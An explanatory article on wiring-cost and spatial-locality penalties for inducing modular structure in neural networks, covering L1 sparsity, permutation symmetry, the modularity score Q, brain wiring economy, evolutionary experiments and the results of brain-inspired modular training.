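# Wiring-cost and spatial locality penalties for inducing modular structure in neural networks

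## Modules, sparse weights and the cost of wiring in brains

Wiring-cost and spatial locality penalties are terms added to the training objective of an artificial neural network that depend on each neuron's position. Artificial networks have no inherent spatial layout, so researchers first assign every neuron a position in a geometric space, a step known as spatial embedding. Training then penalizes long connections or rewards neighbouring neurons for responding alike. The approach is inspired by the brain, where long connections take more material and energy, and different regions do different jobs. Researchers study whether the same pressure gives artificial networks modules, meaning groups of neurons with a job of their own, and whether it still does so in networks large enough to be useful.

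One practical reason to want modularity is that trained networks are hard to interpret and edit. One ability usually draws on neurons spread across the network, and one neuron may contribute to several abilities. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) argue in *Seeing Is Believing* that a network would be much easier to interpret if it were divided into smaller modules, so they invented brain-inspired modular training, now one of the main methods in this field. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that modular designs in engineering let people improve or remove one part at a time, and that a local failure tends to stay local. Similarly, if a neural network's modules were independent of each other, a researcher could inspect the neurons behind one ability, edit them, or delete the ability without harming the rest. A diagram of the network cannot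 establish this independence, so researchers test it with lesions, silencing chosen neurons to see which abilities disappear.

### Weights, losses and penalties

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce one output. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a recurrent network, the neurons in a layer also receive each other's outputs from the previous time step. Each weight belongs to one connection, and a weight of zero has the same effect as no connection.

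Training starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples, and the training procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers who want the network to have some further property add a penalty term:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how heavily the penalty is weighted relative to the task. At λ = 0 the network is trained only on the task, while a very large λ keeps the penalty small but reduces accuracy.

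The L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, drives many of them to zero. For example, if the task loss for a single weight w is ½(w − a)², the task alone favours w = a. Adding λ|w| moves the best value to a − λ when a is larger than λ, and to exactly zero when a lies between −λ and λ. At λ = 0.1, a weight with a = 2 ends up at 1.9, while one with a = 0.05 ends up at 0. A penalty on the squared weight, ½λw², moves the best value to a/(1 + λ) instead, so the small weight shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.045 and never reaches zero. This is because the squared penalty's pull toward zero weakens as the weight shrinks, while the L1 penalty's pull stays constant. The network becomes sparse under the L1 penalty because only connections that help the task enough to offset the penalty keep nonzero weights.

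In practice, gradient descent tends to leave very small weights instead of exact zeros, so researchers have to choose a cut-off below which a weight counts as zero. In *Growing Brains*, for example, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) count a connection as active only if its weight exceeds 0.01 in magnitude.

### Why an ordinary network has no layout

The L1 penalty ignores distance, and so does everything else in ordinary training. Diagrams show the neurons of a layer in a row, but the order of the row is arbitrary. If the third and seventh neurons trade places, and each takes its incoming and outgoing weights along, every product and every sum stays the same and so does the output. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, use this kind of exchange as their basic example of permutation symmetry. In symbols, let a layer compute σ(W₁x), where x is the input,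 W₁ the matrix of incoming weights and σ the fixed function, and let W₂ hold the outgoing weights. A reordering P replaces W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂P⁻¹. Because σ treats every neuron alike,

W₂P⁻¹σ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

A layer of n neurons has n! orderings. A network has at least as many equivalent arrangements as the product of these factorials over its hidden layers (the ones between input and output). *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) traces this count to work from the early 1990s. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, so a network with two such hidden layers has more than 13 trillion equivalent arrangements.

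Reordering the neurons does not change the L1 penalty either, since the penalty sums the same numbers in a different sequence. Training therefore does not favor putting related neurons side by side. Liu and colleagues make this point in *Growing Brains* about fully connected layers, in which every neuron can connect to every neuron of the next layer. In the earlier *Seeing Is Believing*, Liu and colleagues conjecture that this symmetry explains why brains are modular and artificial networks are not. How much of this difference the symmetry can explain depends on how one defines a module.

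### Structure, function and place

Suppose a network has to judge both the colour and the shape of an object. In one recurrent layer, neurons A1, A2 and A3 all connect to each other to form a triangle, as do B1, B2 and B3, and a single connection joins A3 to B1.

Each triangle is a structural module, a group of neurons with stronger connections to each other than to the rest of the network. It may not also be a functional module, which is a group of neurons that serve the same task or subtask. Researchers identify functional modules from activity or from lesions. The A neurons qualify if they are active mainly during colour judgments and silencing them ruins those judgments but not shape judgments. But they could just as well take part in both tasks, in which case the wiring diagram would be a misleading guide to their function.

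Recurrent networks that learn many related tasks often develop clusters of neurons with similar activity, but Liu and colleagues note in *Growing Brains* that the neurons in these clusters are neither close together in space nor strongly connected to each other. They add that such a cluster can be a temporary effect of correlated inputs and may disappear when the inputs change.

The six neurons can be placed on a line, one unit apart. In the order A1, B2, A2, B3, A3, B1, the two groups interleave and the seven connections have a total length of 17. In the order A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3, the total is 9. Wiring cost is the sum over connections of length times absolute weight, so if every weight is 1, these totals are also the wiring costs. The L1 penalty is 7 for both orders, and the network computes the same function in both. If the triangles are functional modules too, only the second order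 has anatomical modularity, meaning that the functional modules are also compact in space and strongly connected within.

### Measuring structural modules with Q

For larger networks researchers need a number, and the usual one is the modularity Q. Newman (2006), in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains the thinking behind it. Counting the connections between groups will not do, since anyone can bring that count to zero by putting the whole network into one group. A good division has fewer connections between groups than chance would produce, and so more inside them. Written group by group, as in *Overlapping modularity at the critical point of k-clique percolation* (2013), the score is

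Q = Σ [ l/M − (d/2M)² ]

where M is the number of connections in the network, l the number inside the group, and d the sum of its members' degrees (a neuron's degree is the number of connections it has). The first term is the share of connections that fall inside the group. The second is the share one would expect if every neuron kept its degree but chose its partners at random.

In the example, M is 7. Each triangle has three connections inside it, and its neurons have degrees 2, 2 and 3, so d = 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.179, so Q is about 0.36. Treating all six neurons as one group gives a Q of exactly 0. Swapping A1 and B2 between the two groups leaves one connection inside each group and gives a Q of about −0.21.

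The formula for Q does not include neurons' positions or tasks. Q is therefore the same for both orders on the line, and it would be the same if the triangles performed no particular function. This also limits the conjecture about symmetry. Because reordering neurons never changes Q, permutation symmetry can explain why an ordinary network has no anatomical layout, but it cannot by itself explain a shortage of structural modules. Explaining that shortage requires a further argument about how penalizing connection length affects the weights.

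The modularity of a whole network is its highest Q over all possible divisions, which McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, place between 0 and just under 1. Even a network with random connections can have a high Q. According to *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, this is because a network can be divided in so many ways that some division will fit chance patterns in its connections. A Q of 0.4 therefore means little without the score of a comparable random network. Maximizing Q can also miss small modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, found that smaller, well-defined groups are most likely to be hidden inside groups with about √(2M) internal connections or fewer, where M is the total number of connections in the network. This threshold is 100 in a network of 5,000 connections.

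### How far brains economise on wire

The case for penalising connections by length comes from anatomy. More than a century ago Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed that the branches of nerve cells save space, time and matter, a principle that Anton-Sanchez, Bielza and colleagues (2016) took as their starting point in *Dendritic and Axonal Wiring Optimization of Cortical GABAergic Interneurons*. A longer axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signal, takes up more volume, uses more energy and delays the signal more. Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, describe the usual approximation of a brain's wiring cost as length times cross-sectional area, summed over all connections. In artificial networks, the absolute weight of a connection stands in for its cross-sectional area. This approximation is more a convenience than a law of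 anatomy. *Surface Optimisation Governs the Local Design of Physical Networks* (2025) found that the branching of real physical networks, including brains, systematically departs from what minimising length or volume would predict.

The neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* mostly sit in clusters called ganglia. Exhaustive searches in *Network Optimization in the Brain* (1991) showed that the real layout of the ganglia needs less wire than any of the 40 million other possible layouts. *Connectivity optimization and the positioning of cortical areas* (2003) concluded that the actual arrangement of areas in the mammalian cortex also minimises the volume of the axons between them.

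Studies with finer data found arrangements that would use less wiring than the real ones. Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, used the positions of 277 individual worm neurons and 95 areas of macaque cortex. They kept every connection and used a search algorithm to rearrange the components, which is the same operation as reordering the six neurons on the line. This reduced total wiring by 48% in the worm and 32% in the macaque. Hayward, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics*, did the same with brain scans of 280 people, with each brain divided into 82 regions. Rearranging the regions reduced total wiring in every brain, by 21.6% on average.

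Part of that saving is physically impossible, because a small region cannot take the place of a large one without pushing its neighbours aside. When only regions of similar size could swap places, the saving fell to 12.5% in the macaque and 3.4% in humans. But this restriction also rules out most possible swaps (96% in the macaque), so the lower figures probably understate the possible saving. Brains use more wiring than the minimum, but it is unclear how much more.

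Brains nonetheless use far less wiring than would be expected by chance. Salova and Kovács (2025), in *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure*, shuffled neuron positions in detailed reconstructions of brain tissue. Total wiring roughly doubled in the fruit fly, tripled in mouse visual cortex and grew more than sixfold in a sample of human cortex. In all three reconstructions, the probability that two neurons were connected fell steeply with distance.

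The remaining long connections seem to be useful because they shorten paths. More than a tenth of the macaque connections in Kaiser and Hilgetag's data span over 40 mm, where the largest possible distance is 69 mm. Kaiser and Hilgetag built comparison networks with the same positions and number of connections, but wired mostly between neighbours. These used up to 90% less wire, but signals between components had to pass through significantly more intermediate stops. The real nervous systems came close to the fewest stops possible for their size. For example, a signal can travel directly from the back of the macaque cortex to the front, but has to take a chain of short hops in the neighbour-wired version.

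*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, October 2026) provides evidence on how this trade affects performance. The study turned the complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain into a network, trained only the strengths of its existing connections, and compared it with rewired versions on simple visual tasks. The fly's wiring reached 64% accuracy in telling circles from stars. Random rewiring without regard to distance reached 70% but used far more wire. Among networks that matched the fly both in total wire and in the mix of short and long connections, the fly's wiring did best.

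Matching the mix of connection lengths is essential. Correig-Fraga and colleagues also removed connections from the randomly rewired networks until their total wire equalled the fly's. This left fewer but longer connections, and the pruned networks still outperformed the fly's. Signals in the model travel only three steps before the readout, which favours long connections, so the result may not hold in a living fly. Within the model, though, a penalty on total wiring cost alone would have favoured the pruned random network over the real brain.

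## Why a charge on length might produce modules, and where the argument can fail

Brains keep most of their connections short, but that does not show that short connections produce modules, in brains or in artificial networks. The case for expecting a wiring-cost penalty to produce them rests on four premises:

1. The task splits into parts that need little information from each other.
2. The penalty makes connections between distant groups of neurons expensive.
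3. Training can find the cheaper arrangement.
4. The groups that form match the parts of the task.

Premise 4 is the result researchers hope for. It needs its own evidence, because a length penalty could produce compact groups of neurons unrelated to the parts of the task.

Premise 2 is mostly arithmetic. The L1 penalty removes a connection when a, the weight that training on the task alone would give, is λ or less. For a connection of length d, the penalty becomes λd|w| and the threshold becomes λd. Suppose λ = 0.1 and a = 0.3. Between neurons one unit apart, the weight settles at 0.2. Between neurons five units apart, the threshold is 0.5, so the weight goes to zero, even though the connection would help the task just as much. A five-unit connection with a = 2 survives at 1.5. A length penalty therefore changes which connections survive, so it can change Q, whereas reordering the neurons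 alone never does.

However, the penalty formula has no term for groups of neurons, so it penalizes a long connection within a functional module as much as an equally long one between two modules. It penalizes connections between modules more heavily only if the neurons of each module already sit together, which makes premise 2 depend on premise 3.

### The early experiments

Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, asked how the modules of the adult brain could develop, given evidence that newborn brains might lack some of them. They gave simulated networks a bias toward short connections, without penalising the number of connections. The networks tended to break tasks into subtasks, and the activity of different recurrent subsystems became decoupled. Individual neurons developed local receptive and projective fields, meaning that each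 received input from a small neighbourhood and sent output to a small neighbourhood. The networks also showed features typical of topographic maps, in which neighbouring neurons respond to similar things. The study predates Q by more than a decade, so it reports no Q score to compare with later results.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, measured the effect in networks that they evolved instead of training by gradient descent. The task used a retina of eight pixels, divided into a left and a right half. Certain patterns on each half counted as objects, and the network had to report whether both halves contained one. The task satisfies premise 1 by design, because a network can judge each half separately and then combine the two yes-or-no answers. The networks had eight inputs, one output and three hidden layers of at most 8, 4 and 2 neurons, which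 allows up to 106 connections.

Each run evolved a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, and better networks left more copies, with random mutations. Fifty runs selected for performance alone. Another fifty also selected for low connection cost, but only 25% of the time. This cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, regardless of their weights. Clune and colleagues computed it after placing the hidden neurons where they made the sum smallest, keeping the inputs and the output fixed.

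| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of patterns answered correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with neurons that solve each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt to a new task | 65 | 3 |

For the new task in the bottom row, networks had to determine whether either half contained an object. The test included only networks that had already mastered the original task. Earlier simulations had produced modular networks by repeatedly switching between goals with shared sub-problems. The connection cost produced similar levels of modularity with one unchanging goal.

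Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at every combination of cost and Q. They found perfect networks throughout the range, including many with high cost and low Q, so selecting for performance alone does not favor modules. Among the lowest-cost perfect networks, Q tended to be higher where cost was lower. The separation of left and right inputs is better evidence for premise 4 than the rise in Q, because it ties the groups to the parts of the task. However, this separation did not appear in 44% of the runs with a cost.

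Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, applied the same squared-length cost to nested logic problems, with 30 runs per condition and networks of up to 58 connections. Networks evolved with the cost had neurons that computed more of the intermediate steps, and they combined the results in stages. When the researchers kept the cost but selected against modularity, Q fell to the level of networks evolved without the cost, yet the networks still solved more of the sub-problems than those did. A connection cost can therefore organise a network around the parts of its task without raising Q.

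### Tasks with shared features

Many tasks do not divide as cleanly as the retina task. Liu and colleagues tested formulas of both kinds in *Seeing Is Believing*. One network was trained to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, which share no inputs, and brain-inspired modular training split it into two parallel modules. Another was trained to output x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². It came to rely on three neurons in one layer, one for each square, and reused them.

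Reuse saves computation, but it rules out a clean split by output. The network needs three connections from x₁² to the outputs, two from x₂² and one from x₃². At least three of these six connections run between pairs, however the squares are paired with the outputs. Giving each output its own module would mean computing x₁² three times. One can still call each square a part of the task, but the squares are not independent abilities that a researcher could delete one at a time, since deleting x₁² ruins all three outputs.

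A network may do better by sharing neurons between two tasks, even when the tasks have separate outputs. Bullinaria's *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems* trained networks to identify which of nine patterns a small image contained and which of nine positions the pattern was in. The networks learned their weights by gradient descent, while simulated evolution set how many hidden neurons served each task or both, favouring networks that learned quickly. When connections were unlimited, the evolved networks used all their hidden neurons for both tasks, from 9 hidden neurons, about the minimum needed, up to 1,000.

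Earlier simulations of this task had favoured separate modules, but they used a squared-error loss, under which learning to answer one question can badly disrupt the other. When Bullinaria let the loss evolve too, the networks ended up with cross-entropy, which is better suited to classification, and modules lost their advantage. Clune and colleagues mention the same dependence on the learning algorithm as a reason to doubt how general Jacobs and Jordan's result is.

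Bullinaria then tried two more pairs of tasks. In each pair, the network classified points on a square in two different ways. With full connectivity, one pair led to shared neurons and the other to separate modules. Which arrangement learns faster depends on how much the classifications overlap, how complex their boundaries are and how their difficulties compare. Premise 1 is therefore hard to check in advance, because a researcher can know that a network has two tasks without knowing whether it should do them separately.

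### Short connections or few connections

A penalty on length also removes connections, and having fewer connections might be enough to produce modules. Experiments by Clune and colleagues give some support to this. When they replaced the squared-length penalty with a count of connections, both Q and performance again rose well above their levels under selection for performance alone. When they shuffled the positions of the eight inputs, so that the pixels of the left half were no longer together, median Q was 0.35, which did not differ significantly from the result with the pixels in order.

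Bullinaria produced modules without assigning positions to neurons. In *The Importance of Neurophysiological Constraints for Modelling the Emergence of Modularity*, Bullinaria capped the proportion of connections from hidden neurons to outputs in networks with 72 hidden neurons, which performed the two tasks about patterns and positions. As the cap fell from 100% to 50%, the number of neurons shared between the tasks fell almost linearly to about zero, and it stayed there under tighter caps. The threshold is 50% because, if two tasks have equally many outputs and each hidden neuron connects to the outputs of only one task, the network uses exactly half of the possible connections. Removing connections at random would have met the cap equally well, so the evolved preference for separate modules reflects an advantage in learning speed.

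The objection also has a statistical basis, because sparse networks tend to have a higher Q even when they perform no task. McDiarmid and Skerman (2016), in *Modularity of regular and treelike graphs*, showed that large random networks with three connections per neuron almost always score between 0.666 and 0.804, while those with twelve score between 0.196 and 0.370. *When are networks truly modular?* concludes that real modularity is especially hard to detect in sparse networks. Mengistu and colleagues generated 20,000 random networks at each possible number of connections, without evolving them or giving them a task, and those with fewer connections again tended to be more modular. They concede that sparsity may explain some or even all of the faster adaptation they saw in modular, hierarchical networks.

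Clune and colleagues tried to separate the effect of sparsity from that of the connection cost by making mutations that remove connections up to ten times as likely as mutations that add them. No modules formed, but the number of connections did not fall either, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether sparsity alone would produce modules.

Some evidence does favour distance. Bullinaria describes simulations with Bowers in which neurons grew connections along chemical gradients. No sign of modularity appeared until they limited how far connections could reach and placed the outputs of the two tasks far enough apart. If this holds more generally, a distance penalty needs a layout that separates the parts of the task, and a researcher who puts all the outputs close together may see little effect.

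Bullinaria also warns that the causation may be reversed in brains. Modules may have evolved because they compute better, and connections may be short because that is the best way to build modules. This would weaken the brain as a precedent for length penalties, but the penalties could still work in artificial networks.

Finding out what length adds requires comparing a length penalty with an L1 penalty in networks that end up with the same number of connections.

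### Whether training finds the cheap arrangement

In the evolutionary experiments, Clune and colleagues computed the best position for every hidden neuron exactly, so evolution only had to find good connections. Ordinary training by gradient descent with fixed positions lacks this advantage, because a neuron's role and position are both random at the start.

In the earlier six-neuron example, the wiring cost falls from 17 to 9 when the two triangles stop interleaving. Gradient descent cannot move a neuron, so to get the same result it would have to shrink one neuron's weights while building up a replacement elsewhere, and the intermediate networks may be worse at the task. Liu and colleagues found that gradient descent can get stuck with long connections still in place, which is why they also swap neurons during training.

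A second difficulty is that modular solutions are rare. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each of a single input. A modular network would have four separate channels. Ordinary training produced networks that mixed the inputs in the early layers and unmixed them before the output, because there are far more ways to do that than to keep them separate.

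Adding random noise of constant size to the neurons did not help. Qian and colleagues showed that such noise is equivalent to a penalty on squared weights, which mixing does not increase. For example, replacing one connection of weight 1 with two of weight 0.71 leaves this penalty unchanged, because 0.71² is about 0.5. The replacement raises an L1 penalty from 1 to about 1.41, so an L1 penalty discourages mixing, and a length penalty discourages it most between distant neurons.

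Noise that grew with a neuron's activity did produce the four channels, without any positions or distances. Stronger noise made the channels clearer but the answers less accurate. The training data needed also grew exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task. This result concerns penalties on weights and activity, but something similar may well apply to distance penalties, since no penalty can separate parts that cannot be distinguished in the data.

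### A high Q without any modules

Suppose training does find a cheap arrangement. It may still not be modular in any useful sense, as a simple ring shows. Place 100 neurons evenly around a circle and connect each one only to its two neighbours. There are 100 connections, all as short as possible. Now cut the ring into 10 arcs of 10 neurons. Each arc has 9 connections inside it, and the degrees of its neurons add up to 20, so

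Q = 10 × [9/100 − (20/200)²] = 10 × (0.09 − 0.01) = 0.8

The arcs are all alike, and the places to cut are arbitrary. Moving every cut five neurons along would put half of each arc into a different group and leave Q at 0.8.

For a ring of n neurons cut into r equal arcs, the score is

Q = 1 − r/n − 1/r

Here r/n is the share of connections that run between arcs, and 1/r is the share expected to fall inside them by chance. Q is highest when r = √n, where it equals 1 − 2/√n. McDiarmid and Skerman confirm that no other division of the ring gives a higher Q when n is a square number. The maximum Q for a ring of 10,000 neurons is therefore 0.98.

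Comparing Q with the score of a random network is the usual safeguard, but it does not catch this problem. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Nunes Amaral, who recommend the comparison in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, also give a formula for rings in which each neuron connects to z neighbours on either side:

Q ≈ 1 − √(2(z + 1)/n)

With z = 5 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.97. Random networks of the same size, also with ten connections per neuron, averaged less than 0.3 in McDiarmid and Skerman's simulations. By that standard the ring is highly modular, even though every stretch of it is the same. The corresponding formula for two dimensions gives about 0.91 for a 100 × 100 grid in which each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. Bagrow (2012), in *Communities and bottlenecks*, found that trees, which are networks without loops, can also have a Q close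 to the maximum, and that the resulting groups pass tests of statistical significance.

Local wiring raises Q by itself, so a high Q under a distance penalty does not show that the network has found the parts of its task. Clune and colleagues saw a similar effect of connection cost when they changed the retina task so that the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on. This task needs information from all eight inputs and has no left and right parts to find. The cost still raised Q, but less than on the original task.

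The same doubt applies to more recent results. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), modularity kept rising with the strength of the penalty in networks with a distance cost, while in the other networks it peaked at a weaker penalty. Liu and colleagues report that brain-inspired modular training gave a higher Q than a plain L1 penalty on every problem they tested. Both findings could mean that distance helps networks find the parts of their tasks, but we would also expect them if the wiring had only become more local. A better comparison network would have the same neuron positions and mix of connection lengths, but otherwise random connections.

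Lower connection cost does not always raise Q, either. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) describes networks evolved to forecast chaotic systems. Selection for accurate forecasts sharply reduced their connection cost, but their modularity stayed within a narrow range.

Premise 4 therefore needs evidence about function. Even modules built into the architecture may not acquire meaningful roles, as *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) points out. The neurons that solved one half of the retina perfectly are good evidence of a division of labour, and lesions can provide more. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Liu and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 59, and it formed a tree with three clearly visible branches. Removing any one branch cut accuracy from 100%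 to 34% or less, which suggests that the branches do not divide the sums between them. Liu and colleagues compare them to voters who reach each answer together.

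## Brain-inspired modular training: placing, penalising and swapping neurons

Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) produced the three-branched network that adds numbers modulo 59. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Liu and colleagues describe the method as an L1 penalty with two additions. The penalty on each weight grows with the length of its connection, and the training program swaps the positions of neurons within a layer at regular intervals. Nobody has to decide in advance how many modules to form or which neurons belong to them.

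### Positions and lengths

In most of the experiments the network lies in a plane. The neurons of a layer sit on a horizontal line, evenly spaced between x = 0 and x = A, and the next layer sits a distance y* above it. A connection from position x in one layer to position x′ in the next has length

d = |x − x′| + y*

This is distance as on a street grid, sideways and then up. Training minimises

total loss = task loss + λ(Σ d|w| + y* Σ|b|)

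Here Σ d|w| is the wiring cost. The b's are biases, constants that neurons add to their weighted sums. The penalty treats each bias like a connection that runs straight up.

The scale A determines how much position matters. At A = 0, all the neurons in a layer share one position, every connection has length y*, and the penalty is ordinary L1 multiplied by y*. For tasks with formulas, Liu and colleagues set A = 2 and y* = 0.1, which makes the penalty per unit of weight about 21 times as large for the longest possible connection as for the shortest. For modular addition, they kept A = 2 but raised y* to 0.5, which reduces the ratio to about 5.

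Raising A also strengthens the penalty as a whole. Two random positions between 0 and A are A/3 apart on average, so with A = 2 and y* = 0.1 the average length is about 0.77, compared with 0.1 at A = 0. Setting A to zero without adjusting λ therefore removes the effect of distance and weakens the whole penalty. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* avoids this problem by dividing all distances by their mean, which keeps the spatial penalty about as strong as a plain L1 penalty.

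### Swapping

A small example shows what swapping does. Two inputs sit at x = 0 and x = 1, two hidden neurons also at 0 and 1, and one output at 0.5. The layers are 0.1 apart and all weights are 1. The inputs connect crosswise, so the left input feeds the right hidden neuron and the right input feeds the left one. Each crosswise connection has length 1.1 and each connection to the output has length 0.6:

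2 × 1.1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.4

If the two hidden neurons trade places and take their weights along, the lower connections run straight up:

2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.4

As with any reordering, the network's function stays the same, and so does the L1 norm, which is 4.

A layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orderings, too many to try. Liu and colleagues therefore give each neuron an importance score, the sum of the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights, and consider only the k highest-scoring neurons in each layer. For each of these, the program calculates the wiring cost of swapping it with every other neuron in the layer, and makes the best swap if it lowers the cost. With k = 30 and 32 neurons, one round tries fewer than 1,000 swaps per layer. A round takes place every S training steps; in the experiments S was 200, so a run of 20,000 steps had 100 rounds. Inputs and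 outputs can also be reordered, except where the inputs are image pixels.

Because the program works on one layer at a time, it cannot remove some crossings, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, two separate channels might run side by side through two inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs, with the spacing and weights of the example above, and cross once, between the hidden layers. The wiring cost is then 2.6. Swapping the two neurons of the upper hidden layer moves the crossing up one layer and leaves the cost unchanged. Swapping only the outputs adds a second crossing and raises the cost to 4.6. Making both swaps would remove the crossing and lower the cost to 0.6, but the program never makes the first swap because it doesn't lower the cost on its own.

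Since Q ignores positions, swapping can raise it only indirectly, by making some connections short enough to survive the penalty in later training. Swapping neurons in a finished network can only rearrange the structure already there. *KAN 2.0* (2024) tried this on two tasks. In one, five outputs each depended on their own pair of input bits, and swapping made the modules of an ordinary network easy to see. The other task took a majority vote within each of three groups of three bits, and then a majority vote over the three results. The overall structure of the ordinary network was unclear on this task with or without swapping.

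### The penalty schedule

Liu and colleagues changed λ during training, which gives the network time to learn the task before the strong penalty removes connections. For the formulas, λ was 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 again for the last 5,000. For modular addition, all three values were a hundred times higher.

The weak final stage probably helps by letting the surviving weights recover. By the earlier rule, a weight that would be 2 on the task alone settles at 2 − λd. With d = 1, it settles at 1 while λ = 1 and rises to 1.9 once λ falls back to 0.1. Neurons that the strong penalty has cut off completely tend to stay unused, because a neuron with almost no incoming or outgoing weight receives almost no gradient.

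For the transformer and the digit images described below, λ only went up, in four stages of 10,000 steps, from 0.001 to 0.3.

### What the trained networks look like

Liu and colleagues also trained a network on a nested formula, the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), which requires computing the sum under the root before taking the root. One layer of the trained network had a single active neuron, whose activity closely followed that sum.

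The networks became so sparse that Liu and colleagues could write down how they did the arithmetic. In the network with separate inputs, for instance, squaring took one hidden neuron and a straight-line term:

x² ≈ 1.84σ(1.53x) − 1.33x

where σ(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the fixed function that each neuron applies. This is very legible, though it isn't very exact. The right-hand side is 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1, where the true value is 1.

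Another task used the 24 permutations, or reorderings, of four objects. Given two permutations, the network had to predict the result of applying both. It first turned each permutation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and after training only nine entries were active. The permutations can be written as 3 × 3 matrices, which have nine entries, so the count agrees with a theory that networks learn such representations. One active entry was +1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones.

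The learned embedding matches the matrices less closely than one would expect from the number nine alone. Liu and colleagues searched for a linear relation between the two from 100 random starting points, and each time the best fit left 56% of the embedding's squared size unexplained. The simple explanation is therefore incomplete, even though the network is easy to read. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the network combines several sparse representations.

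Transformers, the architecture behind language models, needed more adjustments. Liu and colleagues used one with two layers and a single attention head, the component that passes information between positions in a sequence. The network saw one example of a proportional relation, x₁ and y₁ = wx₁, and had to infer w from it to predict wx for a new x. Neurons can swap only within an attention head, although whole heads can also swap. Each layer also adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so all the layers that use this total must share one neuron ordering. Liu and colleagues removed layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales activity, because it works against sparsity. They report that the two-layer network works fine without it.

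It was then easy to see which neurons the transformer used, but harder to tell what each one represented. Several neurons were correlated with w, but none determined it alone, and pairs of neurons encoded it nonlinearly. The main experiment also made the task easier by keeping x₁ away from zero. When Liu and colleagues allowed small values of x₁, where the correct formula y₁x/x₁ blows up, the predictions for those values were poor.

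For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, Liu and colleagues placed the neurons in three-dimensional space, so that each layer formed a flat sheet and the pixels kept their arrangement. Training removed the connections from pixels near the border, which are always blank. Swapping put the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other, probably because the digits look alike. Most weights in the middle layer ended up negative and most in the last layer positive. The researchers take this to mean that the network recognises a digit partly by the patterns the digit lacks.

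### How much an L1 penalty achieves alone

The eighth and last task is to separate two interleaved crescents of points. Liu and colleagues trained networks on all eight tasks with no penalty, with an L1 penalty and with BIMT, and averaged the results over five random starts. In the table, losses are in units of 10⁻⁵ and lower is better; percentages are accuracies. The last column gives the share of BIMT's gain in Q that the L1 penalty achieved alone.

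| Task | Result: none / L1 / BIMT | Q: none / L1 / BIMT | L1's share of the gain in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas with separate inputs | 520 / 790 / 740 | 0.207 / 0.512 / 0.581 | 82% |
| Formulas with shared squares | 1.1 / 1.2 / 8.0 | 0.151 / 0.456 / 0.543 | 78% |
| Nested formula | 12 / 18 / 130 | 0.145 / 0.328 / 0.392 | 74% |
| Two crescents | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0.291 / 0.289 / 0.338 | none |
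| Addition modulo 59 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0.194 / 0.435 / 0.535 | 71% |
| Reorderings of four objects | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0.129 / 0.371 / 0.634 | 48% |
| Transformer regression | 7.8 / 7.2 / 18 | 0.085 / 0.083 / 0.161 | none |
| MNIST digits | 98.5% / 98.4% / 98.2% | 0.073 / 0.099 / 0.238 | 16% |

Sparsity alone accounts for most of the rise in Q on the formulas and on modular addition. BIMT has the highest average Q in every case, but its lead over the L1 penalty is within the reported error ranges for separate inputs, shared squares and the crescents. The distance penalty and swapping add the most to Q on the reorderings, the transformer and MNIST.

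The MNIST result needs the most caution of these. The input pixels are fixed on a grid, so a penalty on connection length makes the wiring around each pixel local. Local wiring alone can raise Q, as in the ring of 100 neurons, so a Q of 0.238 means little without comparison to a random network with the same mix of connection lengths.

Liu and colleagues say that performance drops modestly or not at all. That is fair for the classification tasks, but for the nested formula the loss grew about elevenfold, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.036 instead of 0.011 on outputs that can reach 2.8. The larger error matters more for using the network's predictions than for getting an idea of the formula behind them.

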